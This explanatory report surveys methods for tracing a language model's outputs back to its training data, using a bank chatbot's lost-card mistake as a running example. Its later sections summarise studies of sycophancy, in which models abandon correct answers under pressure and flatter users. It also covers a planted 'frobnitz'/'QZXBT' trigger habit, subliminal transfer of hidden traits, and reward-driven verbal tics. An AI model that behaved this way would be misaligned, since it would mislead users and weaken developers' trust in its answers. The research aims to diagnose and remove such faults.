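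The researchers tested DABGO on small GPT-2-style models, one trained on Wikipedia abstracts and one on literature. For each generated text, they took one training step on the top-ranked passages and measured how much the text's probability changed. With ten Wikipedia passages, the average change was 77.7% for DABGO, 57.0% for lexical search, 8.9% for TrackStar and 8.8% for random passages. On the literary texts, where style mattered more, DABGO's ten passages changed the probability by 355%, compared with 216% for the next best method. In a check with four generated texts, retraining without the passages DABGO chose also did the most damage.

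The comparison somewhat favours DABGO because the measure counts changes in either direction, as DABGO's own score does. TrackStar also had to run without its correction for what similar questions have in common. The study did not include a test of DABGO on a fine-tuned chatbot, so its value to the bank is still unknown.

### When similar examples compete

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared many of these methods on the same tasks, and no method performed best on every task. The table gives the results for 8-billion-parameter models. For finding unsafe examples, a score of 1 means the method ranked every unsafe example above every safe one.

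| Task | Best result | Gradient methods |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing useful fine-tuning data | Similarity of internal states on two of three tests, lexical search on the third | LESS did no better than random choice, at 11 times the computing cost |
| Finding fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 safe ones | Similarity of internal states, 0.989 | LESS, 0.627 |
| The same, with safe replies to unsafe requests mixed in | WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe text, 0.817 | Gradient similarity, 0.442 |
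| Finding the sources of planted false facts | Gradient similarity, which found 62.6% of them in its top 50 | Similarity of internal states was almost level, at 62.5% |

Developers often train models on refusals of harmful requests, which look like the harmful examples but have a different answer. With refusals in the data, the score for comparing internal states fell from 0.989 to 0.585, while WildGuard's barely changed, from 0.827 to 0.817. RepT adds a gradient to the internal state, which might help it tell a refusal from a harmful answer, but the benchmark did not include RepT. In the bank's data, a conversation in which a clerk blocks the lost card first is the same kind of distractor as a refusal.

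The October 2026 study *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* varied such difficulties one at a time. The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. In the simpler of their two tasks, where each fact gave an invented function a fixed output, TRAK found few of the right documents when fifty taught the same fact. EK-FAC found 45% of them, down from 70% when each fact had only one document. The researchers then added distractors, documents in the same format as the test question but about a different function. With these added, TRAK found almost none of the right documents, however many taught each fact, and EK-FAC also did worse. The other gradient methods never found more than 35% of the right documents. Increasing the number of facts had much less effect.

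The study attributes much of this to evidence being diluted across long documents. One remedy is to use a gradient based on the odds, and the other is to average only a document's highest-scoring tokens. In the setting with fifty documents per fact and distractors, a plain dot product of gradients found 1% of the right documents. Averaging only the top ten tokens raised this to 30%, using the odds raised it to 35%, and doing both raised it to 100%. Across six methods and all the settings, the two changes together added between 35 and 72 percentage points on average.

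On an existing benchmark of real facts, the change to the odds again helped all three methods tested, but selecting tokens made little difference. The number of tokens to keep is also a guess when nobody knows the right answer in advance. The study traced only single-token answers, so its advice applies most directly to a decisive word such as "ordered".

### Software and the skill it demands

Developers can use existing libraries instead of programming these methods from scratch. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compare their own open library with three others built for large language models.

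| Library | What it offers | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| dattri-LLM | Several methods, including TracIn, LESS and EK-FAC; collects gradients from existing training code and can store them | The user still needs working training code |
| Kronfluence | EK-FAC, with scores for single tokens | Does not compress gradients or store them for reuse |
| LogIX | Compressed gradients that the user can store and reuse | Works through modified training software |
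| Bergson | Stores compressed or full gradients | Ties in most closely with one popular training tool, the Hugging Face Trainer |

In Liu and colleagues' own tests, dattri-LLM processed on average 3.2 times as many examples per second as the fastest alternative. It also ran several methods on a 110-billion-parameter model, using four graphics processors with 141 gigabytes of memory each. DATE-LM had left EK-FAC out of its comparison on an 8-billion-parameter model because EK-FAC did not scale to that size in the benchmark. The size of model a method can handle therefore depends a good deal on software and hardware.

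None of these libraries is a tool for a customer-service team. With dattri-LLM, collecting gradients can take as little as wrapping one line of an existing training program, but the user needs that program, the model's parameters and the exact training data. The user also has to choose the layers, the amount of compression and the damping, and notice when a ranking consists mostly of long or repetitive texts. The bank's team can contribute knowledge the developer may lack. It can provide the reply it wanted, mark the words where the chatbot went wrong, and judge whether the top-ranked conversations follow the bank's rules.

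### Choosing a method

The sizes in the table are those that researchers have tested, and larger models may be possible with more hardware.

| Question | Model size | Access needed | Method to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of our conversations pushed the chatbot towards this reply? | Up to 8 billion parameters | Parameters and fine-tuning data | Gradient similarity with TrackStar's scaling, using the odds and the highest-scoring tokens |
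| What would change if we removed a set of conversations? | Up to a few hundred million | The same, plus the means to train several copies | TRAK |
| Did a distinct batch of bad examples get into our data? | Up to 70 billion | Parameters and fine-tuning data | RepT, alongside a classifier for the fault if one exists |
| Which part of a long training text mattered? | Up to 52 billion | Parameters, training texts and several large graphics processors | EK-FAC |
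| What lies behind one or two replies, if we can't store gradients? | GPT-2 scale | Parameters and training data | DABGO, as an experiment |
| Which pretraining texts lie behind many factual answers? | Up to 8 billion | Parameters, the whole pretraining set and tens of terabytes of storage | TrackStar |
| Why did a supplier's closed model give this reply? | Any | Only the supplier has it | None that the operator can run; ask the supplier |

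## Searching the training data for matching text

The gradient methods need a developer, the model's parameters and often a large graphics processor. An operator needs only a web browser to search for training text that matches a reply, if somebody has made the training data searchable. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) did this in April 2025 with OLMoTrace, a feature of the Ai2 Playground, a public website where people can chat with Ai2's models. When a user clicks "Show OLMoTrace" under a reply, a few seconds later the page highlights phrases in the reply and lists training documents that contain them word for word.

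OLMoTrace works only for models whose full training data Ai2 has indexed. *Going beyond open data* (Liu, 2025) listed three at launch, the largest being OLMo 2 32B Instruct. In November 2025, Ai2 announced that the tool also worked with Olmo 3. A month later it added Olmo 3.1 to the Playground but did not say whether OLMoTrace covered it. When Ai2 released Olmicro, a newer suite of small models, on 30 November 2026, it still linked to the Playground but again did not mention tracing. The quickest way to check whether a model is covered is to ask it something in the Playground and look for the OLMoTrace button.

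The bank can't use the Playground to trace a reply from its own chatbot or from a commercial model such as Claude. But Ai2 has released the core software for free, so a developer with access to a model's training data can set up the same kind of search.

### How OLMoTrace finds a match

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps.

1. Find every stretch of the reply that occurs word for word in the training data. A stretch can't continue past the end of a sentence or line, begin or end in the middle of a word, or lie inside a longer match.
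2. Keep the rarest stretches. The tool multiplies together the frequencies of a stretch's tokens in the training data, so long stretches of unusual words get the lowest numbers. It keeps about one stretch for every 20 tokens in the reply.
3. Fetch up to ten documents for each stretch, chosen at random if there are more.
4. Join overlapping highlights, and combine excerpts that come from the same document.
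5. Rank the documents with BM25, a standard formula for lexical search. It scores a document by the words it shares with a query, and rare words count for more. The query here is the user's message and the whole reply.

The first step is the hard one because the training data of OLMo 2 32B Instruct contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, and a reply of 450 tokens has about 100,000 stretches of consecutive tokens to search for. OLMoTrace avoids reading through the data by sorting them in advance. Its index, a suffix array, treats every position in the data as the start of a text and lists these texts in dictionary order, so all occurrences of "ordered a new card" are next to each other in the list. Each step of a search halves the part of the list left to search, so finding a phrase takes about 40 steps.

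If the phrase isn't in the list, the two entries it would fall between in dictionary order show how much of its beginning occurs in the training data. So one search from each token of the reply is enough to find the longest match that starts there. According to *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025), an account by OLMoTrace's first author, the idea came from programming contests, where such lists have up to a million entries. OLMoTrace's list needed trillions, too many to hold in memory.

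Liu and colleagues timed the first three steps on 98 conversations, with replies averaging 458 tokens. The steps took 4.46 seconds per reply on a server without graphics processors. An expert rated the top five documents for each conversation from 0 (different topic) to 3 (direct match). An early version of the tool averaged 1.90 for the first document and 1.43 for the top five. The team then adjusted the settings using ratings from GPT-4o, which mostly agreed with the expert's. By GPT-4o's ratings, the final version averaged 1.82 and 1.50, and 55.1% of the top five documents scored at least 2. Nearly half of the documents a user sees first are therefore off topic or too general. The ratings don't measure whether any of the documents affected the reply.

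### What a match shows

A match shows that the phrase was in the training data. Liu and colleagues warn against treating it as the cause of the reply or as evidence that the reply is true. In one of their examples, a model connected the Space Needle in Seattle to the 1962 World's Fair, and OLMoTrace returned ten documents with the same wording. Removing any one of them from the training data would probably not change the answer. A user can follow a document's link to the original web page and judge whether to trust it.

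A match sometimes points to a plausible cause. One OLMo 2 model told users that its knowledge ended in August 2023, although its pretraining data stopped in December 2022. Liu reports that OLMoTrace found the August date in examples from after pretraining, and that Ai2 then removed such dates from the corresponding data for the larger 32B model. An operator's team could have followed this investigation, because the false statement was short, specific and copied. But it was not a controlled test, which would have required retraining the same model without those examples.

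The software developer Willison (2025) reports a less useful result in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*. He asked Olmo 3 for a conference biography of himself, and the model wrongly stated that he had co-founded the AI company Cohere and worked at Anthropic. The matching documents he saw were unrelated to him. One, a text about somebody else, matched the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in". The model had assembled the false claims from ordinary phrases, so a search for those phrases could not show where the claims came from.

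OLMoTrace can also mislead users by joining matches from different documents into one highlight. If one training conversation contains "I've ordered a new card" and another contains "a new card, and it should arrive on Monday", the tool could highlight "I've ordered a new card, and it should arrive on Monday" as a single passage, even if no document contains all of it. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) lists this as one difference between OLMoTrace and SimpleTrace, the paper's rebuilt version of the tool. Users can check a highlight by clicking it and reading the documents behind it.

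The absence of a match is weak evidence that a text had no influence, because a model can learn from a text without repeating its words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this on computer code by renaming the variables in fragments and then searching for the originals. OLMoTrace did well on fragments of 7 tokens, but on fragments longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method. The new names had broken long matches into short pieces that many documents shared. Customers' names, dates and card numbers would break up matches between service conversations in the same way.

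Style is even harder to search for, because a chatbot can be too agreeable in words that no training example contains. Refusals often do match training text, because models use stock phrases such as "I can't help with that", but thousands of documents may contain the phrase, and finding them doesn't show why the model refused this particular request. The bank's chatbot made its mistake by not mentioning blocking the card, and OLMoTrace can't look up words that aren't in the reply.

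The decision may also be too short to trace. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgements by OLMo 2 32B. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in the decision. This is probably largely because a decision takes few words. A label such as "replace card" is also short, so it may be hard to trace for the same reason.

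### Finding the fact and finding the cause

Researchers have compared lexical search with influence methods mainly on facts, because they can check whether a document states a fact. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues built the first such test in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022). They picked facts that a language model did not know and fine-tuned it on Wikipedia sentences that stated them. When the model later got a fact right, they counted the sentences stating it as the correct sources. The lexical method BM25 found these sentences more reliably than the influence method TracIn, even though BM25 made no use of the model.

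Chang and colleagues got a similar result with TrackStar, their gradient method, on an 8-billion-parameter model. For each fact, they also trained the model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. TrackStar's passages did better by this measure. In the first three rows of the table, the score is again 1 divided by the rank of the first correct source, averaged over all the facts.

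| Test | BM25 | Gradient method |
|---|---|---|
| Finding sources of real facts (Akyürek and colleagues) | 0.776 | 0.624 |
| Finding sources of invented facts with varied wording (Akyürek and colleagues) | 0.877 | 1.000 |
| Finding passages that state real facts, among 365 million (Chang and colleagues) | 0.687 | 0.338 |
| Average rise in the answer's probability after training on a top-ten passage (Chang and colleagues) | +0.83% | +2.11% |

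The invented facts help explain the first result. Wikipedia sentences about a real fact tend to repeat the words of the question, which suits BM25. For the second test, Akyürek and colleagues reduced this overlap by giving each invented entity four names, such as "4-entity" and "entity-IV", and paraphrasing the statements. The model also could not have seen the invented facts before. With real facts, a model may already partly predict the answer before it is trained on a given sentence, so the sentence changes it little and has a small gradient. In both tests, the researchers saved computation by having TracIn rank only the correct candidates and a few hundred others per fact, so its scores are upper limits. This strengthens the evidence that TracIn does worse than BM25 on real facts, but makes its perfect score on invented facts less convincing.

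The document that states a fact may not be the one that influenced the model, so a gradient method that misses it has not necessarily failed. In a smaller search by Chang and colleagues, the sentences known to state each fact raised its probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar chose. Some influential passages supported a good guess. For example, the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and TrackStar's top passage was about a professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. The passage doesn't mention Shumye's death, but it could have strengthened a link between the name and Ethiopia.

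This doesn't explain all of TrackStar's misses. Its top passage for the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit was an advertisement for a podcast about comics and 1990s nostalgia. The training-step measure also favors gradient methods over BM25, because it resembles the quantity they calculate. Riedl (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, used TrackStar on Olmo 3 and found the scores of single documents too noisy to show which parts of the training data supported a skill. But Chang and colleagues found that the passages TrackStar retrieved came closer to stating the facts as models grew and trained on more text, so the gap may be smaller for today's larger models.

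The difference is wider for skills than for facts. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to rank 5 million pretraining documents by influence for two Cohere models. They asked each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they found the answer for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the 35-billion-parameter model, whose factual questions were more obscure, the figures were 30% and zero.

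For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a keyword search found documents that contained the answer to one of the steps but ranked outside the top 500. The documents that ranked highly often showed the same procedure applied to other numbers. For questions about the slope of a line, they included JavaScript code for calculating a slope. The sample covered only part of the pretraining data and none of the fine-tuning data, so a more influential match could be in the data it left out. Even so, the result calls for caution about another of OLMoTrace's examples, in which a model's calculation in a competition problem appeared word for word in its training data. Liu suggests that the model could have memorised the calculation, but it could also have learned how to do such calculations from many other documents.

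Ordering a new card without blocking the old one is more like a procedure than a fact. So the bank should not assume that the chatbot learned it from the conversation with the closest wording.

### Both methods on the bank's messages

The bank's five labelled messages are few enough to search by hand. A simplified version of BM25 gives each word a weight:

weight of a word = ln(number of messages / number of messages that contain the word)

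"Card" is in all five messages, so its weight is zero. "Lost" is in three, which gives it a weight of 0.51, and "send" is in one, which gives it 1.61. A message's score is the sum of the weights of the words it shares with the customer's message, "I lost my card, can you send a new one?" The last column repeats the influence function's estimates for the small classifier.

| Training message | Label | Word score | Influence towards "replace card" |
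|---|---|---|---|
| I lost my card and need a new one | replace (wrong) | 4.16 | +0.39 |
| Please send a new card | replace | 2.63 | +0.15 |
| I lost my card | block | 1.53 | −0.20 |
| I need a new card | replace | 1.53 | +0.15 |
| My card is lost | block | 1.02 | −0.20 |

Both methods rank the mislabelled message first. "Please send a new card" ranks second in the word search because of "send", a word this classifier ignores. "I lost my card" and "I need a new card" tie, although they pushed the decision in opposite directions. The full BM25 formula also adjusts for message length and repeated words, which changes the scores but not the top two places.

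With a real collection, the team can do most of this in a spreadsheet with one message and its label per row. They filter for messages that contain "lost" and either "new" or "replacement", then count the labels. If 40 messages match and 31 of them are labeled "replace card", the team has found a conflict with the bank's own rule, regardless of the influence scores. The team should read all 40, because word search ignores meaning. *FASTTRACK* (2024) gives an example in which the keyword search method BM25 looked for text matching a claim about a company's audience. Its second result contradicted the claim, and its third was unrelated.

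The team should then repeat the search with "stolen", "missing", "can't find" and any other words customers use when a card is gone. *FASTTRACK* reports that BM25 found far fewer of the right texts and returned more wrong ones when queries were paraphrased. The customer-service staff have an advantage here because they know how customers write.

For the 5,000 service conversations, the spreadsheet needs one column for the customer's words and another for the clerk's. The team can then search for the omission by filtering for conversations where the customer wrote "lost", the clerk wrote "ordered", and the clerk never wrote "block", "freeze" or "cancel". Some matches will be false alarms, because a clerk may have blocked the card without mentioning it. The filter will also miss conversations about other subjects that trained the chatbot to grant requests exactly as worded, such as one where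 a clerk closes an account the moment the customer asks. Those conversations share almost no words with the lost-card message, so a developer would have to find them with an influence method.

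## Behaviour that no single training example explains

Some behaviours come from thousands of examples that each contribute a little, or from how a developer scored the model's own replies. An influence method will still rank one example first, but removing that example may barely change the behaviour.

### OpenAI's goblins

In late 2025, OpenAI's models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced the habit largely by counting words, without using influence functions.

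1. **Count the word.** After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked colleagues to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%.
2. **Find where it is concentrated.** Mentions rose again with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and one called "Nerdy" produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions.
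3. **Compare replies to the same task.** Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare replies from reward training that mentioned goblins or gremlins with replies that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave the creature replies higher scores in 76.2% of the datasets.
4. **Check whether the habit spread.** The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But as training went on, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions.
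5. **Search the fine-tuning data.** Many of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples contained "goblin" or "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons turned out to be tics too, while most of the frogs were legitimate.

The figures in the second step mean that Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. That alone doesn't show that training was the cause, because the Nerdy instructions asked for playful language. The third step is better evidence because it compares replies to the same task. OpenAI concluded that the habit reinforced itself, because the reward made creature words more common in the model's replies and some of those replies became fine-tuning examples.

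OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company also added an instruction to Codex. Gizmodo quotes it as beginning "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons". OpenAI did not report a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the reward, so the evidence that the reward caused the habit is strong but circumstantial. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, which fits the idea that the habit had reached the shared training data.

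An outside operator could have taken some of these steps.

| Step | Could an outside operator take it? |
|---|---|
| Count the word | Yes, in saved conversations |
| Find where it is concentrated | Yes, across the operator's own products, instructions and model versions |
| Compare the scores of replies to the same task | No, unless the operator ran the reward training |
| Follow the habit through training | No, but an operator can compare one released model with the next |
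| Search the fine-tuning data | Only the examples the operator supplied |
| Remove the reward | No |
| Add an instruction against the habit | Yes |

Gizmodo describes a post by a Google employee that appeared to show him searching his AI agents' messages for "goblin". The bank could similarly count how often each week its chatbot orders a card without mentioning a block. If the rate jumped when the supplier changed models, the team could ask the supplier about that specific change.

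Training data may not explain a habit if the history of the rewards is missing. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four language models. Of these, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "clockmaker" and "lighthouse". One of the models was a version of Olmo 3, whose training data the researchers could search. Fewer than 4% of the stories in its post-training data contained any of the words. The name Elias was 46 times as common in the generated stories as in those training stories.

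The words became more common in later training stages, appearing in 3.0% of the fine-tuning stories, 8.0% of those in the preference data and 10.9% of those in reward training. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training models to avoid adult content and copyrighted characters favoured these harmless stories, but they did not test this. Reading all 3,053 matching stories might still not show why the model preferred them.

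### How a small reward becomes a habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically how a slight bias in a reward can grow. They analyse an idealised form of reward training, which multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(β × reward) and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The number β represents how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. In the simplest case, every reply that shows the habit earns the same reward, and every other reply earns slightly less. Then:

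odds of the habit after training = odds before × e^(β × difference in reward)

Suppose the bank's chatbot grants requests exactly as worded in 30% of its replies, and those replies receive a reward 0.2 higher than the rest. The share rises to 34% with β at 1 and to 54% with β at 5. In this calculation, every reply showing the habit contributes equally to the rise, because each receives the same small bonus. Under the formula, this kind of training can't amplify a habit the model never displays.

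Reward training also breaks influence methods' assumption that the set of examples is fixed. An early reply changes the model, which then writes the later replies, so without the early reply the later examples would have been different. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Snapshot of Influence* that the errors from ignoring this may grow exponentially over training.

The researchers addressed this by explaining one round at a time. In each round, the model generates a batch of examples and then trains on it while the batch stays fixed. They applied TracIn within the round, tracing either the probability of one action or an estimate of how much reward the model would earn. In simple games, the examples that most hindered learning had misleading scores, such as a high score for a step away from the goal. Filtering out harmful examples in every round made training faster and improved the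 final results, including for a language model.

To do this for a chatbot, a developer needs the replies, scores and copies of the model from the round in question. Even then, the result would explain only part of a habit like the goblins, which built up over several generations of models.

### A habit planted for testing

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* tested whether gradient methods can find the replies behind a habit when those replies are already known. The study introduced BehaviorTrace, an open set of tests built around a planted habit of answering the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". A model with 1.5 billion parameters first learned the pairing from ten examples, then went through 1,000 steps of reward training. During the first 200 steps, a random half of its replies could earn a large bonus for containing "QZXBT". A tracing method should find the replies that earned this bonus.

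In a closely matched earlier setup, retraining without those replies weakened the habit by 15 to 35 percentage points in each of three runs. Leaving out the same number of other replies changed nothing.

The first test ranked the training steps. The table shows what share of the top-ranked replies had really earned the bonus.

| Ranking | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method aimed at the habit | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
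| Size of the gradient alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

Ranking by gradient size alone did 4.2 to 4.5 times as well as chance and beat the best targeted method in two of the three runs, even though a gradient's size contains no information about which habit someone is tracing. Size worked because this kind of reward training compares several replies to the same prompt, and the model learns nothing if they all score the same. The bonus made the scores differ, so it also made the gradients larger. The methods had found the steps where the model was learning anything at all. Among those steps, no method did much better than chance, partly because this test gave every reply in a step the same gradient.

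The second test gave each reply its own gradient, using new replies from a saved copy of the model. By then the model wrote "QZXBT" in 82 to 93% of its replies, so replies without it were unusual. The probability the model assigned to each reply identified the habit at least as well as the gradient methods did. After a correction for this probability, the direction of the gradient scored 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629 in the three runs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With a fresh sample of replies from the second run's model, the score fell from 0.624 to 0.526. A researcher who had done only one run could therefore have reported success or failure by chance.

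The habit also varied in strength between runs with identical settings, appearing on anywhere from 40% to 100% of the test prompts. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) reports wide differences between runs of a toy project in which a small model rated its own answers and trained on the ratings. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but one resulting model claimed to be Llama-3 and another claimed to be the Guardian Angel of China. A list of the prompts therefore could not explain why the runs differed.

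The exception in the BehaviorTrace tests was the gradient of the crucial token, which carried a signal in all three runs. Its cosine similarity with a target taken from the model's own uses of "QZXBT" was 0.11 to 0.30. With a target made by placing the word at the start of an invented reply, the similarity was close to zero in two runs and −0.11 in the third, so such a target could point to the wrong replies. The bank should therefore trace "ordered" in the reply its customer received, rather than in an invented sentence. The evidence comes from one small model and a made-up word that any text search would find. The study leaves open whether the signal would survive for a habit spread across a whole reply.

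### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

Sycophancy is such a habit, and it is closer to what the bank complained about than the goblin example is. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured one form of it in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They challenged models' correct answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions with messages such as "Are you sure?" and counted how often the models switched to a wrong answer. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 switched 12% of the time after fine-tuning and 32% after training on preference data.

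Reading the preference data would not have revealed why. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn. The user corrected a fact in just 11, and none of those showed the model wrongly giving in. A language model rated all the pairs and marked 5.9% of the preferred replies and 6.4% of the rejected ones as agreeing with the user, so the data did not favour agreement.

The cause was the choice of models that wrote the replies. In almost half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B had written the preferred reply and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. On the same test, the larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one. Preference training makes a model more like the writer of the preferred replies and less like the writer of the rejected ones, including in ways that no single pair shows. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped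 the labels, so that the smaller model's replies became the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

They then trained 15 models on replies from different pairs of writers. This quantity accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the models' sycophancy:

ln(sycophancy rate of the preferred writer / sycophancy rate of the rejected writer)

Blank and colleagues scored each pair by comparing its activations with the change that preference training had made in the model. Even removing the 60,000 highest-scoring pairs did not reduce sycophancy, although the same method had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63% by filtering out 30,000 pairs. Training on about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs produced the full increase in sycophancy, so a developer could discard over 70% of the dataset and see no improvement. Drawing the replies from a larger pool of models worked better, as training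 on pairs that a judge had selected from 23 models' replies raised sycophancy by less than half as much as training on the full dataset.

But preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open models after each training stage, using three measures of sycophancy. After fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

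Both teams tested Olmo 3 at the 7-billion-parameter size, with very different results.

| Measure | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct multiple-choice answer (Blank and colleagues) | 12% | 32% |
| Giving up a correct answer in mathematics or medicine (Yang and colleagues) | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Agreeing with the user's opinions (Yang and colleagues) | 79.6% | 81.8% |
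| Validating the user in personal matters (Yang and colleagues) | 83.9% | 87.9% |

All four measures rose, so the disagreement is about how much preference training matters. The first two measure nearly the same behaviour, but Yang and colleagues used challenges that became more forceful over four levels and ended with citations. The model often gave in to these even before preference training, which may have left less room for an increase.

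Yang and colleagues also scored samples of the training data against a direction for sycophancy inside each model. In all three families, the four highest-scoring datasets came from fine-tuning. They caution that a high score doesn't prove a dataset caused the behaviour. Other AI models that had themselves been through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so part of the cause may lie in training that outsiders can't inspect.

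The complaint that the bank's chatbot is "too agreeable" is therefore too vague to trace. A chatbot may learn to flatter customers at one stage of training and to give up correct answers under pressure at another.

### Traits in examples that never mention them

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from examples that have no visible connection to that trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and Gisler, He and Qiu describe the experiment in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026). Cloud's team instructed one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait, then trained a second copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

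Gisler and colleagues found the same effect in ordinary sentences. Their teacher, a version of GPT-4.1 nano told to love dolphins, paraphrased sentences about unrelated subjects. A second model removed any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Students trained on the remaining 10,000 paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students whose teacher had no such instruction. When the teacher paraphrased insults to dolphins, such as calling them "vicious bullies", the difference was still 18.1 points. Someone reading those examples to explain the student's preference would find only criticism of dolphins. The effect was also clear for eagles, but small for elephants and wolves and not statistically significant for owls.

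Later work reproduced the effect, but its strength varied with the model and the preference being tested. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) found a strong effect in a Qwen model, a weaker one in Gemma and almost none in Ministral. Training the Qwen student on number sequences from a teacher with a preference for Donald Trump raised the share of its answers naming him from 0.06% to 78%. But students trained on numbers from teachers with a preference for dogs, tigers or elephants became less likely to name those animals. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell the numbers of a teacher with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, when guessing would score 0.50.

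In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters instead of the small added matrices that LoRA uses. It also usually faded when the system prompt changed after training. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. These limits may not protect an operator, because developers often fine-tune with LoRA and may keep the same system prompt when the chatbot goes live. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that another team also found the effect only with LoRA, but took that as a clue to how the effect works rather than a reason to dismiss it.

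Testing for the teacher's trait can miss what the student learned. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students of a teacher with a favourite colour sometimes came to prefer a related colour instead. One existing method tries to prevent traits from transferring by adding the teacher's hidden instruction to the training examples, but *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that methods like this work only if the developer already knows which trait to guard against.

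Suppose the bank's developer has a language model write practice conversations about opening hours and exchange rates, and instructs it to please the customer at all costs. Training on these conversations could make the chatbot more eager to please, even if every one of them is accurate. Gisler and colleagues tested only preferences for animals, so we don't know whether a habit such as skipping a security step would spread in the same way.

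### What to read besides the examples

When behaviour has causes like these, an example's source can matter more than its content. The bank's spreadsheet of conversations should therefore also have columns for the person or model that wrote each reply, the instructions they had, the date, and any score the reply received. The team can then compare all the examples from one source with those from another, which would have been the quickest way to find the fault in Olmo 3's preference data.

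If a language model wrote some of the practice conversations, the team can also test that model directly by sending it the lost-card message with the instructions it had when it wrote them. If the model orders a new card without blocking the old one, its other conversations are suspect, however sensible they look. Gisler and colleagues likewise suggest checking the model that generates the data, since checking the content isn't enough.

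Staff who read the top-ranked conversations will probably find something that looks like a cause, because most conversations about bank cards have something in common with the mistake. To guard against this, the developer can mix ten top-ranked conversations with ten random ones on the same subject and hide which is which. If the staff can't tell them apart, the tracing method may have failed, or the cause may be spread across the data. Reading more conversations won't show which explanation is right, but it can help to retrain the chatbot once without the top-ranked conversations and once without an equal number of random ones, then compare the results.

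## Testing whether the traced examples caused the decision

If the bank's staff can tell the top-ranked conversations from the random ones, the ranking has some connection with the lost-card reply, but this doesn't show that the chatbot would have replied differently without those conversations. From weakest to strongest, the available tests are reading the examples, comparing several methods, removing the examples and retraining, and predicting the results of many retrainings.

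### Reading the examples

Park and colleagues call inspecting the traced examples by eye a useful sanity check, but "often subjective and unreliable". It can expose a useless ranking, such as one that puts the same few odd texts at the top for every reply. But a reader who can tell what a training conversation is about still can't tell how much the model learned from it.

An experiment with the tracing method TRAK shows that plausible traces can be misleading. Its developers fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter language model on short texts and picked 50 questions that it answered correctly. They then repeated the training without some of the texts and averaged the results over eight models.

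| Texts removed | Fall in accuracy on the 50 questions |
|---|---|
| Those TRAK ranked highest | 34% |
| Those that state the answer | 12% |
| Those most similar by lexical search (BM25) | 10% |

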